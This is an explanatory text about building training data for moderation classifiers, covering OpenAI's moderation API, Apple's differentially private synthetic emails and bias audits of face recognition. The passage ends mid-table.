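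The high-scoring and uncertain streams can find only harmful content that the current classifier already partly recognises. A threat in coded language that scores 0.01 will reach annotators only through the random stream, which picks up such threats only as often as they occur in real traffic. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), an audit of five commercial moderation services, found that OpenAI's missed 53% of the hateful texts in a collection that focuses on implicit hate. Active learning may be part of the reason, though all five services had trouble with implicit hate.

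Labelling mistakes matter more when the target is rare. If annotators wrongly marked one harmless message in a thousand as self-harm, a random million messages would yield about 1,000 false examples and 400 real ones. Overall agreement between annotators and auditors would still be very high, because nearly all messages are plainly harmless. OpenAI therefore audited each category separately, checking ten messages that annotators had marked as harmful and ten that the model had classified as harmful. It also split the training set in two, trained a model on each half and used each model to check the labels in the other half.

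### What a score means after enrichment

A classifier trained on data in which 40% of messages are harmful will tend to overstate the risk in data where only 3.4% are. Statisticians call this difference in proportions *prior shift*, and there is a simple correction for it.

By Bayes' rule, the odds that a message x is harmful are

P(harmful | x) / P(safe | x) = [P(x | harmful) / P(x | safe)] × [share harmful / share safe].

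The first factor on the right measures how much more typical the text is of harmful messages than of safe ones. Assume that it is the same in the training set and in the traffic. Dividing the equation for the traffic by the equation for the training set then cancels it. With π for the harmful share in training and π′ for the share in traffic, this leaves

odds in traffic = odds in training × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)].

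With π = 0.4 and π′ = 0.034, the multiplier is 0.0352 / 0.667, or about 0.053. A score of 0.5 means odds of 1 in the training data, so the odds in traffic are 0.053 and the probability is 0.053 / 1.053, or about 0.05.

| Score from the classifier | Probability of harm in traffic |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 0.90 | 0.32 |
| 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.84 |

If a developer removed every message that scored above 0.5, most of the removed messages with scores near 0.5 would be harmless. Weighting the training examples would also correct the overstated scores, but each harmful example would then have a weight of only 0.034 / 0.4 = 0.085, which would undo much of the benefit of finding it. Training on the enriched data and correcting the scores afterwards is usually better.

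The assumption behind the correction is reasonable when a developer adds messages already known to be harmful, but it fits less well when active learning chooses the messages. Active learning selects a message by its text, before anyone has labelled it, so a given text is just as likely to be harmful among the selected messages as in the traffic. A classifier that learned these probabilities perfectly from such messages would need no correction. Real classifiers are imperfect and their training sets mix both kinds of enrichment, so the correct probability of harm for a message scoring 0.5 is probably between 0.05 and 0.5. A developer can estimate it by labelling messages from the random stream that score near 0.5 and calculating the share that are harmful.

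OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) describes the new model's scores as calibrated to reflect the real probability of a violation. But calibration holds only for a particular mix of messages. If the scores were accurate for traffic in which 3.4% of messages are harmful, then on a homework site where 0.1% are harmful, a message scored 0.5 would have about a 3% chance of being harmful.

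### Why "black women." counted as hateful

Early versions of the classifier rated the text "black women." as very likely to be hateful, although it expresses no opinion about anyone. A classifier has *counterfactual bias* if changing only the group mentioned in a sentence changes the score.

The bias comes from the training data. People who write hateful text name the groups they hate, so a model can do quite well by treating those names as signs of hate. OpenAI's training set had 21 examples with the phrase "all immigrants", 17 of them hateful, and the model learned to flag the phrase itself. Public datasets can be very lopsided. Hartmann and colleagues found that 85% of the sentences in HateXplain containing neutral words for minority groups had a hate label.

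Markov and colleagues responded with contrast examples made from templates such as "[subject] is selfish". They labelled an example hateful if the subject was a real group, such as Latinos, and safe if it was an object, such as a black blanket. Hateful and safe examples shared the same structure and insult, and sometimes the word "black", so the model could not rely on any one of these features to tell them apart. Adding 69,000 such examples to the public data raised average precision on hate from 0.417 to 0.551.

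That is a large gain in how well the model ranks hateful text in general, but it doesn't show how often the model flags harmless mentions of a group. The published examples also include no harmless sentence about a real group, such as a remark that Latinos live next door. Without such sentences, every mention of a real group in the templates would still carry a hateful label. Markov and colleagues say the templates reduced the bias but did not remove it. The word "gay" could still raise the hate score, and "her" could still raise the sexual score.

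### Getting more from public and synthetic data

Labelled traffic is expensive, so OpenAI also tried to make public data more useful through *domain adversarial training*, which uses labelled public text and unlabelled traffic. The model has three parts. The first turns each text into a list of numbers, the second uses those numbers to predict whether the text is harmful, and the third, called the critic, uses them to predict whether the text is public data or real traffic. The first part is trained to produce numbers that help the second part but are useless to the critic. If this works, the numbers no longer contain clues such as length and hashtags that separate tweets from customers' prompts, so what the model learned about harm from tweets should also apply to customers' prompts.

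OpenAI's critic gave each text a score, and its success was the gap between its average scores for the two sources:

critic's gap = | average score on public text − average score on traffic |.

Training adjusted the critic to widen the gap, and the rest of the model to minimise its ordinary classification error plus 0.01 times the gap. The table gives average precision on OpenAI's traffic with and without this training, which used 100,000 unlabelled messages.

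| Labelled training data | Hate, without | Hate, with | Self-harm, without | Self-harm, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90,000 public examples | 0.417 | 0.491 | 0.063 | 0.281 |
| Plus 69,000 contrast examples | 0.551 | 0.476 | 0.086 | 0.296 |
| Plus 60,000 labelled messages from traffic | 0.843 | 0.818 | 0.621 | 0.632 |

Domain adversarial training helped a great deal when OpenAI had no labelled traffic. Once it had some, the method hardly helped and made results for hate slightly worse, perhaps because no single set of numbers suited both sources well. Labelled messages from real traffic helped most for both hate and self-harm, which is strong evidence that training data should match real use. The contrast examples did little for self-harm, as expected, because their templates were about hate.

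OpenAI used synthetic data in other ways, with mixed results. It had almost no self-harm examples at the start, so it asked GPT-3 to write some. For variety, it used prompt templates and randomly filled in details such as the narrator, the type of text and the writing level. When a category remained rare after several rounds of active learning, OpenAI showed GPT-3 real harmful examples, asked for more and sent the results to annotators, which brought a clear improvement.

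In another experiment, OpenAI generated twice as many examples as it had in its labelled training set. Instead of having people label them, it counted an example as harmful if the prompt had asked for something harmful. Adding these examples made the classifier worse. Earlier studies had found that such data helped, but most had only a handful of real labels, so even noisy examples added something. OpenAI already had many good labels, and Markov and colleagues suspect that the mislabelled examples reduced the classifier's accuracy.

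Using traffic also meant using customers' private messages. OpenAI obtained those customers' consent and let them opt out. It did not publish the test messages, so outsiders cannot repeat the tests on traffic. Markov and colleagues considered it extremely unlikely that the classifier would leak training data, because it produces only scores, not text. Most of the traffic was in English, so matching it left only about 5% of the training examples in other languages. OpenAI had not yet tested the classifier rigorously in those languages.

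### Newer moderation and misuse classifiers

OpenAI has kept the same basic method. Its *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a loop that combines real messages with identifying details removed, active learning, expert labels and targeted synthetic data. OpenAI reported that, in a test of 40 languages, the model improved on its predecessor by 42% overall and by 70% in languages with little available text, such as Khmer and Swati.

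Other developers rely more on synthetic data, and some have no traffic of their own. The gaming platform Roblox combined public safety datasets with synthetic data to make a training set of more than 384,000 examples, according to *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025). Each public dataset kept its own definitions of harm, which the model received as part of its input. These differing definitions, which had been a nuisance for OpenAI, gave the model practice in following different rules.

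Anthropic's misuse classifiers are meant to stop Claude from helping with dangerous weapons. They are trained on examples that language models write by following a set of written rules, which describe both harmful and harmless requests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic greatly expanded the rules for harmless requests and adjusted the classifiers' thresholds before testing the system on real conversations.

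Synthetic messages, like simulated users, are too tidy. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) warns that a classifier can learn to spot the style of generated text instead of the harm. Its developers gave the generating model real prompts to imitate in length, tone and vocabulary, for both safe and unsafe examples. They also corrected for a tendency to write longer messages than requested, and kept short, fragmentary ones from being tidied up. *BARRED* (2026) notes that synthetic messages can also lack variety, because a model given simple instructions tends to produce the same typical cases repeatedly.

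OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents a different approach, which avoids collecting new examples for every rule. Its two open-weight models take a written policy and a message as input and reason about whether the message breaks the policy, so a developer can change the policy without retraining them. OpenAI trained an internal version by rewarding it when its judgements matched those of human experts, so the training still required labels.

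The written policy has not replaced the large training set. OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better, and that reasoning about every message is slow and expensive. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, it uses small classifiers to pick out the relevant messages and has the reasoning model examine only those. The small classifiers need to miss very little, since the larger model never sees what they let through. (Developers also use classifiers to remove text from pretraining data, where a false alarm costs the model a document and not a user an answer.)

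### False alarms by group and language

Companies publish little about who suffers from false alarms. OpenAI's 2026 document gives average precision for 13 categories of harm but no false-alarm rates by group. It repeats the bias result from the 69,000 contrast examples, but that result is for a much earlier model. OpenAI also published language and bias tests for gpt-oss-safeguard, but *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) explains that the language test measured the models as chatbots, not as classifiers. The bias test had the models answer questions, so it did not measure moderation either.

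Anthropic has tested its misuse classifiers on real traffic. According to *Constitutional Classifiers*, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 randomly chosen Claude conversations, or about 19 more refusals. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) measured refusals across live traffic in the first week after release. Real traffic is the right distribution for estimating how much a classifier inconveniences the average user, but even when the average refusal rate is low, the rate can be high for a small group, such as biology teachers.

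Most of the evidence on how the classifier treats different groups comes from outside audits. Hartmann and colleagues sent five million queries to the five services in 2024, before OpenAI released its current model. When they replaced a word for a majority group with one for a minority group, most services gave higher hate scores, especially for gay people. OpenAI's service was the least biased of the five on this test. But about 15% of the OpenAI false alarms that the researchers examined by hand were neutral sentences that mentioned a group, and 10% were slurs that members of a group had reclaimed. The service's false-alarm rate ranged from 6% on one dataset to 41% on another.

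General-purpose models make the same sort of mistake. *Safety-Flag* (2026) gives the example of someone who wrote that coming out to their parents was hard but freeing. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B flagged the statement, but Gemma 2 9B did not.

Reclaimed slurs are harder, because the same word can be an insult or a greeting. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested moderation systems on 300 posts that members of the relevant communities had labelled. WildGuard, an open classifier from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged every reclaimed use, though its developers had designed it for chatbot requests, not social media posts. Almost every system did worst on a slur that black communities have reclaimed, agreeing with the community's labels no better than chance. The results for OpenAI's model are doubtful, because the paper describes it as writing out its reasons, while OpenAI's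 documentation describes only flags and scores. More data may not help if the wrong people label it. Markov and colleagues acknowledge that a majority vote among annotators can silence the minority whose speech is being judged.

Developers have been quicker to add languages. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reports that one recent classifier covers 17 languages and another 119, but that much of the training data is machine-translated from English. *CREST* (2025) used training data translated into 13 widely used languages and relied on similarities between languages to cover 100. Translated examples lack the insults and threats that speakers of the other language actually use. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) found a modest effect on false alarms in one test, where those from five small general classifiers rose by about 0.9 percentage points in Swahili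 and Amharic.

Dialects of English can cause bigger differences. *Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) used a language model to rewrite prompts for image generators in five dialects, then tested several filters on both versions. One open filter wrongly flagged 15.6% of harmless prompts in Standard American English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English. OpenAI's classifier wrongly flagged only 0.21% of the harmless standard prompts, and its rate barely changed in any dialect. But it detected just 30% of the harmful standard prompts, and its detection rate was 3.1 percentage points lower in African American English.

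Kim and colleagues also retrained the open filter's underlying model with different mixes of dialect, keeping the total number of examples fixed. When every example was in Standard English, the false-alarm rates for the dialects differed from the standard rate by 11.5 percentage points on average. The difference fell to 5.2 points with 0.5% of the examples in dialect and to about 0.1 with 1%, and a perfectly balanced set removed it. This is encouraging for developers who want training data that covers dialects but still closely resembles their traffic. But a language model wrote the dialect in both the training and the test prompts, and real speakers are likely to be more varied.

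## Apple's synthetic emails: learning what users write without reading it

OpenAI's assistant and its moderation classifier learned from messages that customers typed, and contractors read many of those messages. Apple wanted similar evidence of what its users write, but without collecting the text. Its AI features, called Apple Intelligence, include email summaries, writing tools and Genmoji (custom emoji made from a short description). A model that summarises emails should learn from text that resembles real emails, but until 2026 Apple promised not to train its foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind these features, on users' private data or interactions. MacRumors' *Here's How Apple is Working to Improve Apple Intelligence* (2025) links this focus on privacy to Apple's difficulty in collecting enough training data.

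In April 2025, Apple described a way around the problem in *Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy*. A language model generates emails, and Apple counts which ones users' devices pick as most similar to real mail.

### From synthetic emails to votes

Genmoji prompts are short, so Apple can ask about exact words. It polls randomly chosen devices on whether a particular fragment of text has appeared on them, and the devices sometimes send a random reply instead of the true one. Apple can still identify popular prompts from the totals. It learned from them that it should test its models on requests that combine several things, such as a dinosaur in a cowboy hat.

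This doesn't work for emails, because two people rarely write the same long sentence. Apple therefore asks about resemblance instead.

1. A language model writes a large set of emails on many topics, with no knowledge of anyone's mail. Apple's example is an invitation to play tennis the next day.
2. Apple converts each email into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that captures features such as topic, language and length. Similar texts get similar lists, so a computer can measure how alike two texts are by the distance between their embeddings.
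3. Apple sends the embeddings to a small number of devices whose owners have agreed to share Device Analytics, Apple's programme for collecting usage data.
4. Each device takes a few recent emails, computes their embeddings and finds the closest of Apple's.
5. The device reports its choice through a system that adds random noise. Apple learns which synthetic emails won the most votes overall, but not how any one device voted.
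6. Apple uses the winners to train or test its models, or writes variations on them and holds another vote. If the tennis email did well, the next round might include one about soccer.

Apple says only that it built on recent research, but these steps closely match a method called Private Evolution. Sivakanth Gopi of Microsoft Research spoke about that work at Apple's 2025 privacy workshop, in a talk titled *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs*. *Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering* (2026) explains that the method alternates between generating variations and using the real data to vote for the nearest ones. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) describes a version for text that can generate several variants of each candidate and combine their embeddings, so the vote depends less on one choice of words.

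Private Evolution also limits how much each person can affect the result. *Canaries in the Bank* (Aketi, Ullah and Gade, 2026) divides each user's votes by the number of texts the user holds and caps the total, so someone with 10,000 emails has no more influence than someone with 50. Apple likewise collects one signal from each device, so its target distribution comes closer to weighting users equally than to weighting emails equally.

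The vote can only rank the candidate emails, and each device picks the nearest one even when none is close. If Apple's model had written nothing about funerals, the devices of people arranging one might vote for an email about a family visit, and the totals would look normal. Later rounds of variation could produce a funeral email, but this isn't guaranteed. Importance weighting also can't make up for kinds of examples that are missing from the data.

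### What differential privacy guarantees

*Differential privacy* is a mathematical limit on how much a published result can depend on any one person's data. Let M be a procedure that includes some randomness, such as a noisy poll, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's data. In the standard definition, given by Bao, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings*, every set of possible results O must satisfy

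Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ.

The smaller the parameter ε (epsilon), the stronger the protection. With ε = 1, including or leaving out the person can make any result at most 2.7 times as likely. With ε = 10 the limit is about 22,000 times, which by itself rules out very little. A second parameter, δ (delta), is a tiny allowance for cases in which the limit fails. If ε and δ were both zero, every result would be equally likely with or without the person, so the results would contain no information about anybody.

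The definition also depends on what counts as one person's data. Bao and colleagues protect a single text and assume each user holds only one, while Aketi and colleagues protect everything a user contributes. The second approach is more useful to someone with fifty emails about the same illness.

*Randomised response* is a simple way to achieve differential privacy. Suppose a company asks a million devices whether their owners have ever requested a certain emoji. Each device sends the true answer half the time. Otherwise it sends yes or no at random, with equal probability. (These settings are illustrative, not Apple's.)

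| | Answers yes | Answers no |
|---|---|---|
| Owner has requested it | 75% | 25% |
| Owner has not | 25% | 75% |

Either answer is at most three times as likely from one kind of owner as from the other, so e^ε = 3 and ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. If 2% of owners have made the request, a yes from one device raises the chance that its owner is one of them to only about 6%. Repeating the question weakens the protection. If a device answered it ten times with fresh coin flips, the limit would rise from 3 to 3^10, or about 59,000.

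The company can still estimate the total. If p is the true share of owners who have made the request, the expected share of yes answers is 0.25 + 0.5p. If 26% of devices say yes, then p = (0.26 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 0.02, or 2%. The standard error is

√(0.26 × 0.74 / 1,000,000) / 0.5 ≈ 0.0009,

or about 0.09 percentage points. The company would estimate that 20,000 people had made the request, give or take about 900.

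### Why rare requests disappear

If only 200 of the million owners have made the request, they add about 100 yes answers to the 250,000 or so that coin flips produce anyway. Chance alone moves that number by about 430, so the company cannot tell this request from one that nobody has made.

Even with 1,700 people, the result would be only two standard errors above zero. That might be enough for a single question, but if a company polled 10,000 unused terms, about 230 would pass the same test by chance. The company would therefore need a stricter threshold, which would require more people.

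Weaker privacy lowers the threshold. If the devices gave the true answer nine times in ten, ε would rise to ln 19, or about 2.9, and the standard error for a rare request would fall to about 240 people. Apple does not state its ε in its post, but says it sets the noise so that hundreds of people must use the same term before Apple can discover it.

The protection therefore hides rare requests by design, because a prompt that only one person has written may contain a name or a secret. But it also hides requests that mention an unusual disability, are written in a little-used language or ask for something dangerous in a new way. If hateful threats were as rare among owners as among OpenAI's prompts, only 170 owners in a million would have written one, too few to detect in the illustrative poll. OpenAI found its examples by having people read individual messages, which Apple's method is meant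 to prevent.

More participants would make it easier to detect a request made by a fixed share of owners. With 100 million devices, a request made by 0.02% of owners would come from 20,000 people and stand about 2.3 standard errors above zero. But a request made by only 200 people worldwide would become harder to detect, because the noise grows with the number of devices. Embeddings also help by pooling different wordings of the same topic into votes for one candidate, which can make up for rare wording but much less for a rare topic.

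Keeping only the candidates with the most votes removes even more rare cases. In one test, Aketi and colleagues kept just the top 5% of ordinary candidates in each round. To make the synthetic emails match real proportions, a developer would have to use the vote totals as weights, and even then the noise would hide the least popular topics.

Randomised response also gives devices that send false replies some extra influence. In the illustrative poll, a device that always reports yes adds (1 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 1.5 people to the estimate, so 2,000 such devices would add 3,000. Anonymous replies would make these devices harder to trace. In the email vote, at least, an attacker could only promote text written by Apple's model, which makes it much harder to plant harmful examples.

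### How much the votes reveal in practice

The guarantee covers the worst case, so actual leakage may be lower. Aketi and colleagues at Meta measured the leakage for Private Evolution. They assumed a server that follows the rules but can replace 64 of its 8,192 candidates with ones chosen to reveal whether one known user took part. They ran the voting many times with and without that user, then calculated the smallest ε consistent with how often the server guessed correctly.

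| What the server adds | Restaurant and business reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.268 | 0.252 |
| Paraphrases of a real user's texts | 0.560 | 0.682 |
| Random strings resembling those of an invented user | 1.110 | 1.088 |
| Theoretical limit | 1.695 | 1.695 |

For real users, the attacks reached at most about 40% of the limit. The invented user, whose texts were random strings, was much easier to detect. No real mailbox looks like that, but the result fits the worry that people who write unusual things are the most exposed. These figures are minimums, because a cleverer attack might do better.

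Bao and colleagues point out that differential privacy limits what a result reveals about whether someone's text was in the data, but doesn't stop a synthetic text from closely resembling a rare real one. They call a text infrequent if fewer than t texts lie within a distance r of it, and require that synthetic texts almost never fall near an infrequent text.

Each device converts its text to an embedding, reduces it to fewer numbers and finds which cell of a randomly placed grid it falls in. The system keeps only cells that contain many users' texts, publishes a noisy average for each, and has a model turn the averages back into text. Users take part in two short phases, whereas repeated voting can mean sending thousands of candidates to every device over tens of rounds. The method relies on two servers that do not collude. On four datasets, its synthetic text was about as useful as text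 from the best method that collects everyone's text in one place. The extra protection deliberately leaves rare cases out of the training data.

### Does the noise harm small groups more?

The same amount of noise distorts a small count more than a large one. An error of 50 is 5% of a group of 1,000 but half of a group of 100. Private synthetic data is therefore likely to describe minorities less well, and experiments partly confirm this.

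*Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) generated synthetic records from nearly 490,000 American census survey records, which covered about ten times as many white people as black people. It compared how often each pair of traits, such as a given education and a given income, occurred together in the real and synthetic records. The table shows the average mismatch for men, from 0 (a perfect match) to 100 (no overlap), for AIM, the best of the methods tested. Results for women were similar.

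| Privacy | White men, one model for all | Black men, one model for all | White men, separate models | Black men, separate models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 1 | 2.86 | 8.60 | 2.57 | 8.12 |
| ε = 10 | 1.95 | 8.22 | 1.41 | 4.44 |
| ε = 100 | 2.70 | 11.04 | 1.41 | 2.92 |
| No noise | 3.17 | 12.03 | 1.55 | 2.98 |

The match was about three to four times worse for black men under every setting of the shared model, including the one without noise (an imperfect comparison, because the researchers had to build their own noiseless version of AIM). So privacy cannot be the main cause. More likely, a single model learns the relationships that hold for the white majority and applies them to everyone.

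Giving each group its own model removed most of the gap when the noise was weak. Under the stronger privacy of ε = 1 it barely helped, because each small group's model had only that group's records to offset the noise. At that setting, income classifiers trained on the data even did worse for black people with separate models than with a shared one.

In *Not All Minorities Are Equal*, Archbold, Hassan and Cheung (2026) trained an image generator on 100,000 computer-rendered faces, then trained it further on real photographs with no privacy noise, with ε = 10 or with ε = 1. To measure the damage, they trained classifiers on the generated faces and tested them on real ones. On FairFace, a collection labelled by race, gender and age, the classifiers' average score fell from 0.872 without noise to 0.595 at ε = 10 and 0.514 at ε = 1, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

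At ε = 10, performance fell more for the smaller FairFace groups, with a correlation of −0.73 between a group's share of the data and its drop in performance. At ε = 1 the correlation vanished, probably because the classifiers were close to guessing for everyone. In CelebA, a second dataset, group size explained almost none of the drop at either setting. For example, classifiers became much worse at recognising smiling, even though it is common in that dataset. Archbold and colleagues suggest that noise more easily destroys traits that occupy a small part of the face.

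The choice of method can reverse the effect on group sizes. *Robin Hood and Matthew Effects* (2021) found that one private generator, PrivBayes, gave minority groups a larger share of the synthetic data than they had in the real data, while another, PATE-GAN, gave them a smaller share. When one class was much rarer than the rest, PATE-GAN could fail to generate it at all, even with weak privacy. A larger share is not always an improvement, since the extra records may describe the group badly.

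Apple (2026) lists this last paper among those discussed at its privacy workshop that year, so its researchers know of the problem. None of these experiments tested Apple's voting method, which adds noise to the votes and not to the language model. A topic popular only with a small group would still get few votes relative to the noise, but an email that won would be as fluent as any other.

### What Apple has changed since

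Apple has published no measurements of whether the synthetic emails improved its summaries. Its post still says that the company will "soon" begin using the method for summaries with users who share Device Analytics. When Apple introduced its third generation of foundation models in June 2026, human judges preferred text from the smaller on-device model on 45.6% of prompts and text from its predecessor on 23.3%. Apple had also changed the models' design and scaled up their training, so it is unclear how much the synthetic emails contributed, if at all.

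Apple's policy on private data has also changed. In its January dataset disclosure, Apple (2026) said it did not train foundation models on users' private data or interactions, though it might collect aggregate trends from people who shared Device Analytics. Apple repeated the promise in its June announcement. According to MacTechNews' *Siri AI und KI-Training*, Apple added an exception after the end of August for users who explicitly choose to help improve the models.

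iOS 27, released on 14 September, added a setting that lets users who turn on the new Siri share their text and audio from Siri, Dictation and Translate with Apple (Miller, 2026, *iOS 27 adds new opt-in setting for sharing data*). Apple had already collected the same material from consenting users, but had used it only for Siri and Dictation. *Opting Into Training Siri AI and Apple Foundation Models* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report that reviewers may examine some of it. Apple says it does not link the data to users' accounts and takes steps to remove personal details.

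The setting does not cover stored email, and Apple's September disclosure still provides for aggregate trends, so the new data supplement the voting method. Apple may have made the change because votes can show that many people write about tennis, but not what someone asked Siri next after it misunderstood them.

### Who agrees to take part

Both sources of data depend on volunteers, and Apple has not published a comparison of the people who agree with those who refuse. The two groups could easily differ, because lawyers, doctors and people hiding from a violent partner have good reasons to refuse, and their emails are probably about unusual subjects.

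A large sample does not solve this. Suppose that 30% of users share their data and 2% of them write about legal disputes, compared with 5% of everyone else. The true share is 0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 5% = 4.1%. A million volunteers in the earlier poll would give an estimate of about 2%, with a standard error of 0.09 points from the noise. The estimate would be about 2.1 points too low because of who volunteered, an error more than twenty times the standard error.

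The design of the consent screen affects who volunteers. MacTechNews notes that the new Siri screen highlights the button for sharing in blue, while the grey alternative reads "Not Now", which suggests that the system will ask again. This pressure probably makes the volunteers more like users in general, because it brings in people with no strong views, but it also makes their consent less meaningful.

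Apple cannot use importance weights to correct for uneven participation, because it keeps votes separate from any account or device identity and so does not know which came from older people or lawyers. It could ask devices to report such traits with added noise, and a Partnership on AI paper discussed at its 2026 workshop covers using private statistics to check for bias across demographic groups. But every extra question uses up some of the privacy guarantee, and Apple can tell that a group is underrepresented only if the group is large enough to detect despite the noise.

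## Face recognition: adding the people who were missing

Apple cannot tell which kinds of people have declined to send it data, but a researcher can look through a collection of photographs and count who is in it. Buolamwini and Gebru did this in *Gender Shades* (2018) for two collections that researchers used to test face software. People with lighter skin made up 79.6% of IJB-A, which the US government had released as a geographically diverse set, and 86.2% of Adience. Only 4.4% of the people in IJB-A were darker-skinned women, so a company could have tested its software on IJB-A and hardly noticed that it failed on these women.

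### The Gender Shades audit

Buolamwini and Gebru built a test set from the official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament. They chose Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, where women hold many of the seats and most people have either quite dark or quite light skin. A dermatologist gave each face one of six skin types, and the researchers counted the three lightest as "lighter" and the rest as "darker". Darker women, darker men, lighter women and lighter men each made up between 21% and 30% of the set. The set covered the four groups well but did not reflect any real population of users.

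In spring 2017 they ran the photographs through three commercial services that label a face as male or female. The table gives the percentage of faces each service mislabelled.

| Service | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ (China) | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

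The mix of people in a test set strongly affects the average error. With the same error rate for each group, IBM's service would have had an overall error of about 5% on a set with IJB-A's proportions, less than half of the 12.1% above, even though it would still have mislabelled a third of the darker women.

The African photographs were generally of lower quality than the European ones, which could have explained the result. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked at South Africa alone, where the parliament's photographs were sharp and consistent, and showed people of many skin types. All of Microsoft's errors there were on darker women, for whom its error rate was 23.8%. IBM's error rate for the same group was 33.1%, and Face++'s was 36.0%.

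The audit is weaker evidence about the cause, because none of the companies disclosed its training data. The researchers could only infer that the data contained too few darker-skinned women. They also warned that skin colour might not be the whole explanation, because darker skin may go along with face shapes or ways of presenting as a woman that were rare in the training data.

### The re-audit in 2018

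The researchers sent their results to the three companies in December 2017 and published them, with the companies' names, two months later. All three released new versions within seven months of publication. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018. The error rate for darker women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The gap in error rates between the best-served and worst-served groups had shrunk from 20.8 points to 1.5 at Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++ and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. Errors on lighter men, already close to zero, did not rise.

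Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the first audit had not named. Amazon's service mislabelled 31.4% of darker women and Kairos's mislabelled 22.5%, while neither mislabelled any lighter men. This suggests public pressure mattered, although nobody knows how these two services would have done a year earlier.

Microsoft and IBM both implied that broader training data had caused much of the improvement, but they did not publish the data or say what else they had changed. They could also have tuned their services to this test. The researchers had not shared the photographs, but parliaments publish them, and the first paper explained how to assemble the set. The scoring method can also make a large difference. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker women on its own version of the test, against 17.0% in the re-audit, because it had counted only answers in which its software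 was at least 99% confident.

### False matches and missed matches

*Gender Shades* tested gender classifiers, not face recognition systems, though newspapers and campaigners often cite it as evidence about face recognition. A gender classifier assigns a label to one photograph, whereas a face recognition system estimates whether two photographs show the same person. The recognition system converts each face into an embedding, as Apple does with emails, and reports a match if the embeddings' similarity is above a threshold.

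Such a system can make a *false match*, treating photographs of two people as the same person, or a *missed match*, failing to connect two photographs of the same person. Raising the threshold for a match reduces false matches but causes more missed ones. When a phone uses face recognition to unlock, a missed match is a nuisance to the owner, while a false match lets in a stranger. When police search for a suspect, a false match can put an innocent person in jail, and a missed match can leave the suspect unidentified.

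The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition systems for both false matches and missed matches. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18 million photographs from American visa, immigration, border and police files. False-match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while missed-match rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. In good-quality photographs, false matches were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and least common among Eastern Europeans. They were also more common among women than men, and among children and the elderly than among the middle-aged.

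Several algorithms from Chinese developers had low false-match rates for East Asian faces. This is some of the best evidence that training data matter, because those developers presumably trained on many more East Asian faces, though NIST did not see the training sets. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* lists under-representation in training data as one possible reason for false matches, but attributes most of them to real similarity between faces. Missed matches depend heavily on the photograph, and a camera that underexposes dark skin will cause them no matter how good the training data are.

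In a June talk, *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026) showed results for one recent algorithm on men aged 20 to 35, with the same threshold for everyone. Pairs of men born in Poland produced about one false match in 24,000 comparisons. The rate was about one in 2,600 for Mexico, one in 1,600 for Vietnam and one in 1,550 for Ghana, more than 15 times the Polish rate. Comparing a Ghanaian man with a Polish man almost never produced a false match. These figures are for a single algorithm, but according to Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, the gaps between groups persisted in NIST's September results even as the ranking of the best algorithms changed.

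Small false match rates add up when a system searches a large collection. Suppose it compares one man's photograph with those of 10,000 other men of his age and country of birth. At the rates above, it would produce about 0.4 false matches for a Polish man and 6.5 for a Ghanaian man. An operator would normally set a stricter threshold for a search of this size, and some search algorithms do not make separate comparisons. In 2019 Grother and colleagues found a few very accurate search algorithms with no detectable difference in false matches between groups, so large gaps are not inevitable.

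### How many images a small group needs

NIST measures finished products, so its results cannot show what would happen if a developer added a thousand faces from one group. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, studied this question directly, using other kinds of data. They modelled a group's error as

error ≈ σ² × m^(−p) + τ² × n^(−q) + δ,

where m is the number of training examples from that group and n is the number from all groups together. The first term is the part of the error that only the group's own examples can reduce. The second is the part that anybody's examples can reduce, and δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. The constants σ and τ set the size of each part, and the exponents p and q set how quickly it shrinks.

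Suppose a developer can afford 10,000 images for a system with two groups of users, one with 90% of the users and the other with 10%. For simplicity, we assume each group's error is one over the square root of its number of images (p = 0.5, with no second or third term).

| Share of images from the smaller group | Error, larger group | Error, smaller group | Average over users |
|---|---|---|---|
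| 10% (proportional) | 0.0105 | 0.0316 | 0.0126 |
| 19% (lowest average) | 0.0111 | 0.0231 | 0.0123 |
| 50% (equal) | 0.0141 | 0.0141 | 0.0141 |

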